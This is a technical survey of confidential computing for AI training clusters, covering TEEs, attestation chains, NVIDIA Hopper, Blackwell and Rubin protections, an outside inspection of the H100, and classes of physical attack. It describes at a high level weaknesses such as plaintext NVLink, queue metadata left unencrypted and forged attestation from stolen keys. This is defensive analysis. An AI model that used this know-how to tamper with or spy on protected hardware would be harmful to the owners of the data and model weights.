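# Confidential computing for AI training clusters and its resistance to physical attack

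## What confidential computing protects and what counts as a physical attack

Confidential computing protects data and code in use, meaning while a processor works on them, by processing them inside hardware that the machine's operator cannot read or alter. It matters most to people who run software on someone else's computers, such as cloud customers. NVIDIA extended the technique from ordinary processors to accelerators with its Hopper chips. Accelerators, mostly GPUs, are chips built for AI arithmetic, and companies use them to train large models.

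Encryption routinely protects data stored on a disk or sent over a network, but not data in use, because an ordinary processor computes on plaintext. For an AI developer, that plaintext includes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), the training data, and the gradients (the corrections that training computes for each weight). According to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI's *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), a cloud provider has unrestricted access to the memory of the ordinary virtual machines it hosts. A customer who encrypts every disk and connection must therefore still trust the provider not to misuse that access while the data is being processed.

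### The protected region and what it rests on

The usual definitions come from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), a paper by the field's industry body, the Confidential Computing Consortium. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a machine in which outsiders cannot view or change data or change the running code. Outsiders include the host operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer into virtual machines), the administrators and the owner of the building. The consortium does not promise absolute security, but says it aims to make an attack by the owner or operator economically or logically unviable. An attack that is uneconomic for them could still be worthwhile for others, such as states.

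Intel's older SGX technology puts part of a single program in a TEE, so developers have to split their software to use it. A confidential virtual machine puts a whole virtual machine in the TEE, including the operating system, so existing programs run unchanged. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP work this way. NVIDIA's H100 accelerator cannot operate in its protected mode without a confidential virtual machine to set it up, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), a reconstruction of how the H100 implements confidential computing.

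CPUs protect data mainly by encrypting memory. Main memory (DRAM) sits on separate modules outside the processor's package, the sealed unit that holds the die. An encryption engine in the processor's memory controller encrypts data leaving the package and decrypts it on return, so it is in plaintext only inside the package. Each confidential virtual machine has its own temporary key. An accelerator's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), by contrast, shares a package with the die, and Gu and colleagues point out that code and data must be in plaintext there for the accelerator to use them. The H100 therefore encrypts data crossing the link to the CPU and protects HBM through access control and the physical difficulty of getting into the package.

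The trusted computing base is the set of components that must behave correctly for these protections to hold. ANSSI divides it into what the manufacturer supplies (the processor, the memory controller, the encryption engine and their firmware) and what the user supplies (the software inside the TEE). The host firmware, host operating system and hypervisor are excluded, which accounts for much of the gain in security because they are large programs with many flaws. A TEE does not protect the components inside the trusted computing base from their own flaws, so a training program with an ordinary security hole is as easy to exploit inside a TEE as outside. An intruder in the confidential virtual machine also gains access to the accelerator, because the virtual machine has full authority to configure it.

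Each layer of software can check the next one before starting it, but nothing checks the bottom layer. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues call such a component a "root of trust" in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the internet engineering community's reference text on attestation. It generates no evidence about itself, so somebody, typically the manufacturer, has to vouch for it. In an accelerator, the root of trust consists of a small security processor, its unchangeable boot code and the secrets fused into the chip. NVIDIA says it introduced its on-die root of trust with Hopper.

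### One attestation from start to finish

Suppose a company has stored a model's encrypted weights on rented machines and wants to continue training there. It will release the decryption key only to a genuine TEE running the company's code. Asking the operator to confirm this would be pointless because, as Bursell says in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, the operator is the party the customer did not trust in the first place. Attestation provides a signed hardware report instead.

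In the factory, NVIDIA burns a secret identity key into fuses on each H100 chip and issues a certificate for it. When the chip starts, its fixed boot code loads and authenticates the first piece of firmware. The chip then derives an attestation key from the fused secret and measurements of the firmware. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes. The chip uses the identity key to sign a certificate for the attestation key, which links the two keys.

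A verifier, here a program inside the confidential virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates. They lead from the attestation key through the individual device, the authority that provisioned it and the chip model up to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root certificate it received with its own copy, so that a tampered driver cannot supply a false one. It checks each signature and queries an NVIDIA service to learn whether NVIDIA has revoked any certificate.

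The verifier fetches the report only after that. The report is signed with the attestation key and contains 64 records, each with the hash of some piece of firmware or configuration. NVIDIA publishes signed files of the values it expects for each firmware and driver version. The verifier compares the records with these reference values, and if any record does not match, it concludes that the accelerator is not in the expected state. In the consortium's general version of the protocol, the verifier also sends a new challenge at the start and checks that the signed answer contains it, so that it does not accept an old report made when the machine was sound.

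A program inside the virtual machine checks the accelerator, but the company outside needs a second report, from the CPU, before it can rely on that check. This report contains the processor model, the firmware version and a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents, and is signed with a key that Intel or AMD certifies. If the hash matches the company's own image, and that image includes the program that checks the accelerator, the company has grounds to trust the program's result.

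The key server can now decide whether to release the key. Birkholz and colleagues list this as a standard use of attestation, in which a service withholds a machine-learning model, or the key to one, until the device requesting it passes appraisal. ANSSI insists that the check cover both hardware and code before any secret is released, because a genuine TEE running altered code would give the key to the attacker. The report can include a session key, which lets the server send the decryption key to the TEE through an operator who cannot read it.

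The definition in the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) requires attestation as well as active hardware protection. Without attestation, nothing prevents sensitive data from being sent to a machine whose protection is off or out of date. However, according to the same paper, measurements mainly describe the software at launch. If an attacker exploits a flaw an hour later, the attestation does not reveal it.

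### Inside a training cluster

Gu and colleagues' test machine is a typical building block of a training cluster, with two AMD server processors and eight H100 accelerators, each with 80 GB of HBM. The CPUs run the operating system, prepare data and assign work to the accelerators, which they connect to over PCIe, the standard connection for expansion devices. A much faster scale-up network, such as NVIDIA's NVLink, joins the accelerators within a server or rack. A scale-out network of InfiniBand or Ethernet joins servers and racks into a cluster, and networked storage holds the training data and saved copies of the model.

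Large models need all of this because their training data structures don't fit in one server. In a common training recipe, each weight takes 16 bytes: two for the weight, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages kept by the optimizer (the rule for updating weights). A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 1,120 GB before counting intermediate results, while one accelerator holds 80 GB and the whole server 640 GB. Unless some of this data moves to CPU memory, the model has to be spread over at least fourteen accelerators in two servers, and any data they need from one another has to travel between them.

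In one training step, the CPUs read a batch of examples from storage, decrypt it and pass it over PCIe into HBM. The accelerators compute the model's predictions, and those that share a copy of the model exchange activations, the intermediate results of that computation, mostly over the scale-up network. The accelerators then compare the predictions with the correct answers and work backwards to a gradient for each weight. Different groups of accelerators have processed different examples, so they combine their gradients with an all-reduce, a collective operation that gives every participant the sum of all contributions. In a large run, the all-reduce crosses the scale-out network as well. Each accelerator then updates its share of the weights. The cluster periodically writes a checkpoint, a full copy of the model and the optimizer's values, to storage.

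An eavesdropper could therefore target training data passing over PCIe, activations and gradients passing between accelerators, or a checkpoint, which contains the entire model. Published inspection covers only part of this. Gu and colleagues tested a single accelerator and its link to the CPU because their platform did not support protected operation across several accelerators.

### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

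Protecting this traffic can mean three things, and hardware may provide one without the others. Suppose a program writes the values v₁, v₂, …, vₙ one after another to the same memory address.

- Confidentiality means that someone who sees the stored bytes learns none of the values.
- Integrity means that a later read returns a value the program itself wrote there, or else raises an error.
- Freshness means that the read returns vₙ, the latest value, and not a replayed earlier one.

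Encryption alone provides only confidentiality. If an attacker alters ciphertext blindly, it will decrypt to nonsense, and the program will compute with that nonsense unless the change is detected. An authentication tag, a checksum that only the holder of a key can produce, makes the change detectable. But an old value still matches its old tag, so freshness also requires a value that changes with every write. The H100's encrypted transfers use a counter-like value that both ends advance after each operation, so a recording of earlier traffic fails authentication. Doing the same for a large main memory is harder because the processor needs a trustworthy record of the latest version of every block.

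If confidentiality fails during a training run, an attacker can read the weights or the data. If integrity fails, the attacker can change gradients and so change what the model learns. If freshness fails, the attacker can undo a correction by feeding the cluster an older, authentic checkpoint. Bursell describes another use for integrity. If training runs in a TEE, the signed measurement of the data sets and training software can accompany the finished model as evidence of where it came from.

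Freshness is the least settled of the three. The consortium does not list it separately in its definition of a TEE, and calls replay and rollback a grey area that some vendors cover and others do not. Reshetova and Bilbao's *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization* lists freshness with the other two among the properties a misbehaving host can attack in data moving to and from devices.

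Confidential computing does not guarantee availability, because the host allocates processor time, memory and network bandwidth and can withdraw them at any moment. *Confidential Computing*, by Bertani, Caraccio and colleagues, compares four commercial CPU designs, all of which leave denial of service against the protected machine out of scope. A cluster's operator can therefore always stop a training run, and confidential computing can at most keep the operator from reading the run or changing it undetected.

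### Classes of physical attack

A physical attack requires the attacker, or a device the attacker has planted, to be at the machine. Side-channel attacks, which exploit leaks through timing, power use or emissions, may or may not be physical. Some need instruments next to the chip, while ordinary software on the same computer can carry out others by timing its own operations.

The standard classification groups physical attacks by what happens to the chip's package. Older texts mentioned only non-invasive and invasive attacks. Skorobogatov's *Semi-Invasive Attacks* (2001) introduced a class between them, in which the attacker opens the package but leaves the chip's protective surface layer intact and makes no contact with its internal wiring. Attacks in all three classes can be either passive, where the attacker only observes the device, or active, where the attacker disturbs it.

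| Class | The package | Passive example | Active example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-invasive | Stays intact | Measuring power use while the chip handles a key | Disturbing the supply voltage so that the chip executes a wrong instruction |
| Semi-invasive | Open, circuits untouched | Photographing the faint light of switching transistors | Changing a stored bit with a laser |
| Invasive | Open, circuits touched or altered | Reading an internal wire with a needle probe | Cutting or adding a connection with an ion beam |

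The consortium gives a simple example of a passive, non-invasive attack. A common method in elliptic-curve cryptography goes through a secret number bit by bit, performing a doubling for each 0 and a doubling followed by an addition for each 1. If additions and doublings draw different amounts of power, a recording of the power use reveals the secret number. Performing a dummy addition after the doubling for each 0 removes this particular signal.

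Skorobogatov had smartcards and microcontrollers in mind, where the memory worth attacking is on the chip. On a server, the same definitions class some powerful attacks as non-invasive, the mildest category. One example is an interposer attack, in which a device placed between the processor and memory records or alters the traffic. Somebody has to open the server to install the device, but the processor's package stays intact. With HBM, the memory is inside the accelerator's package, so an attacker has to open the package to listen to the memory traffic directly. Gu and colleagues judge that dense modern packaging makes this difficult and likely to destroy the silicon.

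Physical attacks cost more as they become more invasive. The lecture *Hardware Security of Semiconductor Chips* (2011) labels non-invasive attacks "low-cost", semi-invasive ones "affordable" and invasive ones "expensive". Skorobogatov estimated that invasive attacks take hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory. The ordering probably still holds for AI accelerators, but the price levels do not carry over because they come from much simpler chips. Attacks that leave the chip's package intact have another advantage, since the owner may never notice that a key was stolen and so never revoke it.

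### Attackers by access and budget

ANSSI sorts attackers by their position: another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or a member of its supply chain. Attackers with physical access also differ widely in how much time and money they have.

A thief with a few minutes can pull out a disk or a memory module, or plug a device into a port. DRAM keeps its contents briefly without power, and longer when cold, so the thief can read data from a stolen module if it is unencrypted. Memory encryption works as intended against this attacker because the module contains ciphertext and the key stays in the processor.

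A technician who has days to work and a legitimate reason to be in the room can install an interposer or measuring equipment, put the server back into service and return later for the recordings. The server has to keep working, which favours non-invasive methods. Sources disagree about which physical attacks confidential computing claims to cover. The consortium counts cold-memory theft and bus monitoring as basic physical attacks within its scope and excludes only long or invasive work on the chip, but ANSSI reports that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets. The consortium's 2026 paper is closer to ANSSI's account, stating that protection does not extend to all physical attacks and relies partly on the physical security of the data centre.

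A laboratory that keeps the hardware can use every class of attack and can ruin chips while it learns. It does not need to own the machine that holds the data, because the most valuable thing it has may be an attestation key. With the key from one genuine chip, the laboratory can sign attestation reports for a machine that protects nothing. A verifier that accepts any certified chip will send its secrets to that machine until someone discovers the theft and the manufacturer revokes the certificate. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that attestations carry no information about who hosts a confidential virtual machine, so the verifier cannot identify the operator from the report.

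Birkholz and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which a verifier accepts only particular devices, such as those on its owner's premises, instead of everything a manufacturer has certified. This excludes devices in a stranger's laboratory. It helps much less when the suspected attacker owns the cluster, since the owner can take the hardware, provide the skills and equipment to attack it, and keep trying for as long as it lasts. ANSSI advises users who fear targeted attacks by their provider to find a provider they trust or to run their own hardware behind their own physical protection.

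## What chip makers specify and what outside inspection has found

Researchers proposed confidential computing for GPUs several years before anyone sold it, and Gu and colleagues describe two early designs. Graviton (2018) required changes to the GPU's command processor, which its designers could only emulate because NVIDIA's chips are proprietary. HIX (2019) instead changed the connection between CPU and GPU, but it did not protect against hardware attacks on PCIe or GPU memory. NVIDIA could change its own chips, and its Hopper became the first commercial GPU with confidential computing. The company has published overviews and part of its driver code, but it keeps the firmware and the meaning of most control registers secret. Customers therefore have to distinguish between what NVIDIA has announced, what its released software supports, and what outsiders have checked.

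### Hopper with a single accelerator

According to *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), NVIDIA's goals for the chip are to prevent the host from reading or altering the code and data in a customer's virtual machine, and to prevent anyone from extracting them with an interposer on PCIe or the CPU's memory bus. Nertney classes interposers as "basic physical attacks", the only physical attacks NVIDIA commits to stopping.

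The H100 sets aside most of its HBM as a compute protected region, which holds the model's code and data in plaintext. A firewall on the PCIe connection blocks the host from this region and from most of the chip's control registers. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, any attempt it makes to access memory outside the region causes a fault. A program on the accelerator therefore cannot write the weights directly to memory that the host can read. It has to use the copy engines, which move data in bulk and encrypt whatever they carry out of the region.

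The accelerator cannot read the virtual machine's private memory either, because the CPU blocks all devices by default. The two exchange data through what NVIDIA calls a bounce buffer, a staging area in shared memory that the host can read. To send a batch of training examples, the driver inside the virtual machine encrypts them and writes the ciphertext to the buffer. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe, checks its authentication tag and decrypts it into the protected region. Results return by the same route. The host and anyone tapping the PCIe connection see only ciphertext, but the extra copying and the encryption on the CPU slow the transfers.

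Servers also have maintenance routes that bypass PCIe traffic. A baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, can normally query and update every component. In protected mode, the H100 gives it only general information about the card's health. The chip also disables its debugging port and its performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. Developers can use a special mode that enables the counters and leaves encryption on. However, accelerators started in that mode fail attestation, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's August 2025 software (NVIDIA, 2025). Whenever the operator switches modes, the chip resets and blocks access to its memory until firmware has wiped it.

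Protected mode does not support some ordinary programming features. The most important one for training is GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write accelerator memory without going through the CPU. NVIDIA lists it as incompatible with confidential computing in the August 2025 release. Gradients sent to another server must therefore pass through CPU memory first.

### How the driver and the accelerator agree on keys

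The staging buffer protects data only if the driver and the accelerator share keys that the host does not have. They establish these keys through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating a device and opening an encrypted session with it. The driver starts the session, and the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor that manages the accelerator, responds.

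The driver and the accelerator agree on a shared value through a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In the textbook version, both sides have the same prime number p and base g. The driver picks a secret number a and sends gᵃ mod p, and the accelerator picks a secret number b and sends gᵇ mod p. Each then raises the number it received to the power of its own secret, modulo p, which gives both of them gᵃᵇ mod p. The host can record both messages but cannot feasibly work out the shared value from them if p is large and well chosen.

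A host that alters the messages is more dangerous than one that only records them. It could run one exchange with the driver and another with the accelerator, then decrypt and re-encrypt everything passing between them. The driver therefore relies on the certificates and the attestation report to confirm that the accelerator itself is at the other end. Nertney includes retrieving this report in the session setup. But this protects the session only if someone makes the check compulsory. According to NVIDIA, the driver blocks work until the attestation software or the user sets a "ready" bit, so a careless customer can set it by hand without checking anything.

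Gu and colleagues found that the H100's driver derives 44 keys from the shared secret. Six protect traffic with the GSP and six protect traffic with another security processor, SEC2. The other 32 belong to eight logical copy engines. Each engine has two keys for ordinary programs and two for the operating system's kernel, one for each direction of traffic.

The copy engines use AES-GCM, a method that encrypts and authenticates in one operation. Both ends advance a 96-bit counter-like value called an initialization vector. Repeating a value under the same key would weaken the protection, so both ends must change keys before the values run out. As of August 2025, NVIDIA did not support key changes on Blackwell or in Hopper's eight-accelerator mode. It told users of the Hopper mode to shut down the virtual machine and start it again to get new keys, and warned that an attacker with physical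 or administrator access could meanwhile collect ciphertext and try to break the key. Such an attacker can collect far more ciphertext from a training run that lasts for weeks than from a short job.

The keys disappear when the driver unloads. The accelerator then cannot open another session until a reset has wiped its memory. A host that forces the driver to restart can therefore interrupt the work but cannot access the data left in the accelerator.

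### The IBM Research and Ohio State inspection

Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University examined how much of this design they could confirm on a real H100. The chip's firmware runs where outsiders cannot observe it, so they monitored its communication with the surrounding software. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers. The main components of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform, are closed-source, so they substituted a modified encryption library to catch CUDA's calls to it. They also read the shared memory from the host, as an attacker would. They then compared what they saw with NVIDIA's patents, papers and talks.

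Three small processors do most of the security work:

- The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts early and checks the signature on the GSP's firmware before the GSP can run it.
- The GSP manages the accelerator, answers the driver in the SPDM session and encrypts its own messages to the driver.
- The Secure Processor (SEC2) sets up the protected region, produces attestation reports, checks signed commands and wipes memory. It alone can access the identity key in the chip's fuses.

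This division of tasks between the FSP and SEC2 is partly inference. Speakers at NVIDIA's GTC conference in 2023 said the FSP switches on protected mode and performs attestation, but NVIDIA's patents assign both tasks to SEC2. The difference matters little to customers because both processors belong to the trusted computing base.

To test the firewall, the team read all 16 MB of the H100's control registers from the host, four bytes at a time, which took about 4.2 million reads. With protection off, 7.94% of the reads returned a non-zero value. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero, 0.19% returned an error and 1,042, about 0.02%, still returned a non-zero value. The firewall therefore hides nearly everything, as NVIDIA claims. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what the 1,042 exposed registers contain, and the test cannot show which registers the host can still change, because it only read them.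 Gu and colleagues called on NVIDIA to explain what the exposed registers do and why they need to stay open.

The team then traced six routes by which data crosses PCIe and found several weaknesses in the protection. The most serious is in the queues that carry commands from the driver to the GSP and status messages back. Both sides encrypt the contents of each message but leave the queue's metadata in plaintext in shared memory, including entry addresses, sequence numbers, the number of elements in a message, and pointers to the next entry to read or write. A host can use this metadata to see when commands pass and sometimes to infer their type. It may also be able to make the GSP skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the pointers, although it cannot forge a command without the key. The researchers inferred this from the queue's structure and did not report carrying out such an attack.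 They propose encrypting the metadata too.

Gu and colleagues also looked for leaks through timing. They recorded 4,394 memory transfers between the CPU and the GSP over the whole life of one confidential virtual machine, 453 reads and 3,941 writes. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes took about the same time regardless of size, because fixed overhead took up most of each request. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer, so a host watching the queue could tell large transfers from small ones. They call this a potential timing channel and did not recover any secret through it. The leak is probably minor for training, because most of the data should travel through the copy engines. Making every request take the same time, or adding random delays, would obscure the signal.

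Another weakness arises because SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt. When the driver frees some of the accelerator's memory, it sends SEC2 signed commands to wipe it. The signature prevents the host from changing the commands, but the host can read them and can alter the unprotected signal that reports completion. A false signal could in principle lead the driver to treat memory as clean before SEC2 has finished wiping it.

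None of these findings shows weights or training data crossing PCIe in plaintext. But Gu and colleagues could see least of the route that matters most for training, in which CUDA's closed software moves the data sets, weights and program code. They could only watch the software fetch keys and call encryption functions. They list the route's confidentiality and integrity as unknown and describe how it probably works. They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security staff.

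The study is also limited to one H100, without any traffic between accelerators, and to driver versions 550 and 570. Its conclusions about the firmware are indirect. The researchers worked only through software and attached no instruments to the PCIe connection or the chip, so their results provide little evidence about resistance to physical attack.

### Eight Hopper accelerators with unencrypted NVLink

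NVIDIA originally planned to encrypt traffic between Hopper accelerators too. In Nertney's 2023 account, the sending accelerator would encrypt data into an unprotected part of its own memory, and the receiving accelerator would collect and decrypt it. Copy engines would have to encrypt and decrypt every exchange, which is a serious drawback in training, where accelerators exchange data at every step.

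NVIDIA dropped NVLink encryption in Protected PCIe, the mode it offers for servers with eight H100 or H200 accelerators. In announcing the change, NVIDIA said it was "to improve performance". The mode assigns all eight accelerators, and the four NVSwitch chips that route traffic between them, to one confidential virtual machine. PCIe traffic remains encrypted, and attestation covers both the switches and the accelerators, but NVLink carries plaintext. NVIDIA writes in its attestation software documentation that the mode "adjusts the security model to trust NVLink data", which makes the links and switches part of the trusted computing base.

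This only slightly weakens protection against other customers, since no other virtual machine shares the eight accelerators, but it weakens protection more against somebody who can open the server. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user asked whether a physical attack could compromise NVLink data. The reply was that it could, but that the attacker would face practical difficulties. NVLink is proprietary, so equipment to record and decode it may be hard to find. The attacker would also probably have to modify the circuit board, which might disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice slower performance or corrupted data.

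These difficulties would probably stop a thief, and perhaps a technician working alone. They are less likely to stop the operator of a large cluster, who has many identical servers to practise on and can reuse a working method.

NVIDIA's description of the threat changed along with the product. In 2023, Nertney wrote that the easiest attack to picture was someone reading a customer's data from the "physical PCIe or NVLink connections." *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) keeps the example but mentions only PCIe. It still states that all requests and responses to or from the GPU must be encrypted, which contradicts its own description of Protected PCIe.

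Both of Hopper's modes have shipped. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its Confidential Containers architecture, a tested way of deploying AI software in TEEs, include single H100 and H200 accelerators as well as Protected PCIe. According to NVIDIA, Protected PCIe works only on air-cooled servers with eight accelerators and four switches, all assigned to one virtual machine. All accelerators in a server must run in the same mode.

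### Blackwell's encrypted NVLink

Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, has encryption hardware in NVLink itself, so data no longer has to pass through the copy engines. In *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, a respondent said the hardware encrypts and decrypts at or near the full speed of the link. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which up to eight Blackwell accelerators belong to one confidential virtual machine and encrypt all traffic between them.

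Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper, dated August 2025, presents this mode as currently supported, but in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA allowed only one Blackwell accelerator per confidential virtual machine and called the restriction temporary. A forum user who tried eight reported that NVLink did not appear, and learned that support would come in a later release. Another user later confirmed that servers with eight B200 accelerators worked with driver 590 and "full NVLink encryption".

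That is good evidence that the feature reached customers but weak evidence that it is secure, because the user did not describe recording the traffic or trying to alter it. The H100 inspection doesn't show that it is secure either, because Blackwell differs from Hopper in more than NVLink. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver code that SEC2 can start the GSP on Blackwell, whereas the FSP does this on Hopper. Blackwell's start-up process would therefore need a separate inspection.

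### Replacing the staging buffers

Encrypted NVLink leaves the connection to the CPU as it was, with its staging buffers and software encryption. Chip makers want to replace this arrangement with trusted I/O, which would let an approved accelerator read and write the confidential virtual machine's private memory directly. Gu and colleagues describe three standards that have to work together:

- SPDM authenticates the device and sets up the secure session.
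- Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts and authenticates the traffic on the PCIe link in hardware.
- The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) governs how a device joins a confidential virtual machine and leaves it again.

The host and the device each also need a trusted manager. The host's manager enforces the security policy, and the device's manager helps it establish the secure channel.

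When an operator assigns an accelerator to a virtual machine, the host contacts the device's manager through SPDM. The trusted manager on the host checks the accelerator's identity and firmware measurements against its policy, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision. If the virtual machine accepts the accelerator, the CPU lets it access private memory. The accelerator can then fetch a batch of training data directly, and the PCIe hardware encrypts the data in transit.

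Intel and AMD implement the CPU's part differently. In Intel's TDX Connect, the trusted TDX module controls which private memory the device's requests can reach, and a mark on each encrypted packet identifies it as trusted traffic. AMD's SEV-TIO records each device's security status in a table in the hardware that controls device access to memory. A customer needs support in the CPU, the accelerator, the firmware and the drivers. Any PCIe switch between the CPU and the accelerator must also be able to forward the encrypted packets.

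Trusted I/O should remove one cause of the weaknesses in the H100. With staging buffers, programmers must decide which data structures to encrypt, and they can overlook some, as with the queue metadata. IDE encrypts the whole link, and structures that now lie in shared memory could move to private memory. But the virtual machine has to trust the accelerator more, because a compromised accelerator that has joined through trusted I/O can access private memory as well as the shared memory it could reach with staging buffers.

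As of early 2026, neither Hopper nor Blackwell used TDISP and IDE. Gu and colleagues, citing NVIDIA's notes for driver 590, report that both generations still supported only encrypted transfers through staging buffers. Nertney and Mandakolathur's white paper presents TDISP and IDE as an alternative for Blackwell systems with suitable CPUs and software, but elsewhere describes them as a future feature. Linux gained initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, and its developers planned to add more in later versions.

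### Vera Rubin's rack-wide claim

NVIDIA's next-generation Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 Rubin GPUs with 36 Vera CPUs in one rack, which NVIDIA claims to protect as a single unit. *Inside the NVIDIA Rubin Platform* describes the system as the "first rack-scale trusted execution environment". If the protection covers every processor and link in the rack, a training job could use 72 accelerators without sending plaintext between them, compared with the eight that Blackwell's mode allows.

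NVIDIA's accelerators need a confidential virtual machine to run confidential computing, and NVIDIA states that its earlier Grace CPU does not support confidential computing. Racks that pair Blackwell accelerators with Grace CPUs therefore cannot use it, even though Blackwell can encrypt NVLink. The newer Vera CPU does support it. Vera CPUs and Rubin GPUs also share a single address space over the direct NVLink-C2C connection, whereas the H100 uses PCIe, so findings about staging buffers on the H100 may not apply to them.

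The website HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Vera Rubin had begun shipping, but customers may not yet be able to switch on rack-wide protection. The experience with Blackwell is a reason to wait for the feature to appear in release notes before assuming it is available. The table summarises the evidence for each configuration.

| Configuration | Link to CPU | Links between accelerators | HBM contents | Availability | Inspected by Gu and colleagues |
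|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one accelerator | Encrypted | Not used | Plaintext | Shipped | Yes, on an H100 |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Encrypted | Plaintext | Plaintext | Shipped | No |
| Blackwell B200, one accelerator | Encrypted | Not used | Not stated | Shipped by August 2025 | No |
| Blackwell B200, up to eight | Encrypted | Encrypted | Not stated | Working with driver 590, according to a user | No |
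| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Protection claimed | Protection claimed | Unconfirmed | Hardware shipping, protected mode unconfirmed | No |

### Plaintext in the package and the written threat models

Nertney states that the H100's HBM "is not encrypted". NVIDIA considers memory inside the package secure against common attack tools such as interposers, and leaving it unencrypted lets the accelerator use its full memory bandwidth.

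Nertney and Mandakolathur do not say whether the B200 encrypts its HBM. The RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition, also a Blackwell product, keeps its memory in separate chips outside the package, and NVIDIA states that it encrypts the traffic to them. The company therefore seems to encrypt memory that an interposer could reach and to rely on the package to protect the rest. If so, the B200's HBM is probably in plaintext, but this is an inference. NVIDIA claims a rack-scale TEE for Rubin, but that does not mean Rubin's HBM4 is encrypted, because the H100 provides a TEE with plaintext HBM.

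NVIDIA's written threat model distinguishes "basic" from "sophisticated" physical attacks. Nertney and Mandakolathur place "Sophisticated physical attacks" out of scope, together with denial of service, but do not define the term. Their examples of basic attacks are interposers on PCIe and on the CPU's memory bus. Gu and colleagues interpret the exclusion as covering "decapsulation [opening the package] to probe internal interconnects or on-package HBM". This is a natural reading, but NVIDIA does not use that wording.

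Nertney and Mandakolathur discuss the maintenance controller, the debugging port and the performance counters as routes for side-channel attacks. They do not mention measuring the chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions from outside, or disturbing its supply voltage. These methods are less drastic because they leave the package intact, but a customer cannot tell from the white paper whether NVIDIA regards them as basic or sophisticated.

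NVIDIA's promise about interposers depends partly on Intel or AMD, whose memory encryption is meant to stop interposers from leaking data on the CPU's memory bus. If ANSSI is right that hardware vendors exclude physical attacks from their security targets, NVIDIA is promising customers a protection that Intel and AMD do not claim to provide.

Customers also have to trust NVIDIA. Nertney writes that during manufacturing, NVIDIA destroys every copy of each H100's private identity key except the one in the chip. Customers cannot verify this from an attestation report, because a report signed with a retained copy would look the same.

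### Accelerators from other makers

AMD, Google and Amazon also design accelerators for training, but NVIDIA's specifications and the H100 inspection do not show how well those are protected. AMD's SEV-TIO lets the company's server CPUs admit a trusted device, but it does not by itself make AMD's Instinct accelerators trusted devices. Gu and colleagues mention research designs for some other kinds of accelerator, whose hardware researchers can generally change more freely than that of GPUs.

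Customers mostly rent Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips from the company that designed them, which raises an additional problem of trust. When customers rent an NVIDIA accelerator, NVIDIA vouches for the hardware and a different company operates it. If Google or Amazon alone certified the attestation keys of its own chips, the operator would be vouching for itself, and customers would need an outside check on the hardware or the certificates before an attestation could protect them from the operator.

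## What protecting a whole training cluster would require

NVIDIA's confidential modes for its HGX B200 and B300 servers cover up to eight accelerators, while a large training run can use thousands spread over many racks. To protect the whole run, a developer would have to check every device that handles plaintext and encrypt the data everywhere else. Microsoft Research and the chip maker Graphcore worked out many of the steps for a smaller system. *Confidential Machine Learning within Graphcore IPUs* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2022) describes extensions to Graphcore's accelerator, the IPU, that let several organisations train a model together on a server whose CPU they do not trust. A later version appeared in 2023 as *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator*.

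### One job from launch to release

Suppose a developer wants to train a model on 10,000 accelerators that belong to someone else, using data from two outside companies. The table lists what the developer must attest, encrypt and keep fresh at each stage. A node is one server in the cluster.

| Stage | Attest | Encrypt | Keep fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admitting nodes | Every device that will handle plaintext, with its firmware and software | The program and the keys sent to the node | The attestation reports |
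| Loading data | The program that will read the data | Training examples on disk and in transit | The order of the examples |
| Exchanging gradients within a rack | The accelerators, and any switch that adds gradients | All traffic on the scale-up network | Every message |
| Exchanging gradients between racks | Network cards, unless they carry only ciphertext | All traffic on the scale-out network | Every message |
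| Writing checkpoints | The nodes that write and later read them | The whole checkpoint | Which checkpoint is the latest |
| Replacing failed nodes | The replacement | The state it receives | The list of members |
| Updating firmware | The new version, before the node rejoins | Any keys that must survive the restart | The oldest version still allowed |
| Releasing the weights | The recipient, if it is another TEE | The final weights | Which weights are final |

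Vaswani and colleagues' compiler turns the training program into encrypted binaries and a job manifest. The manifest contains a hash of each IPU's binary and a schedule for loading keys. The device's security chip generates a new public key for the job, and the attestation report covers this key, the manifest, and the certificates of everyone supplying data or code. Each party checks the report before sending its decryption keys to the device. Parties that distrust one another can each compile the same source code and compare manifests.

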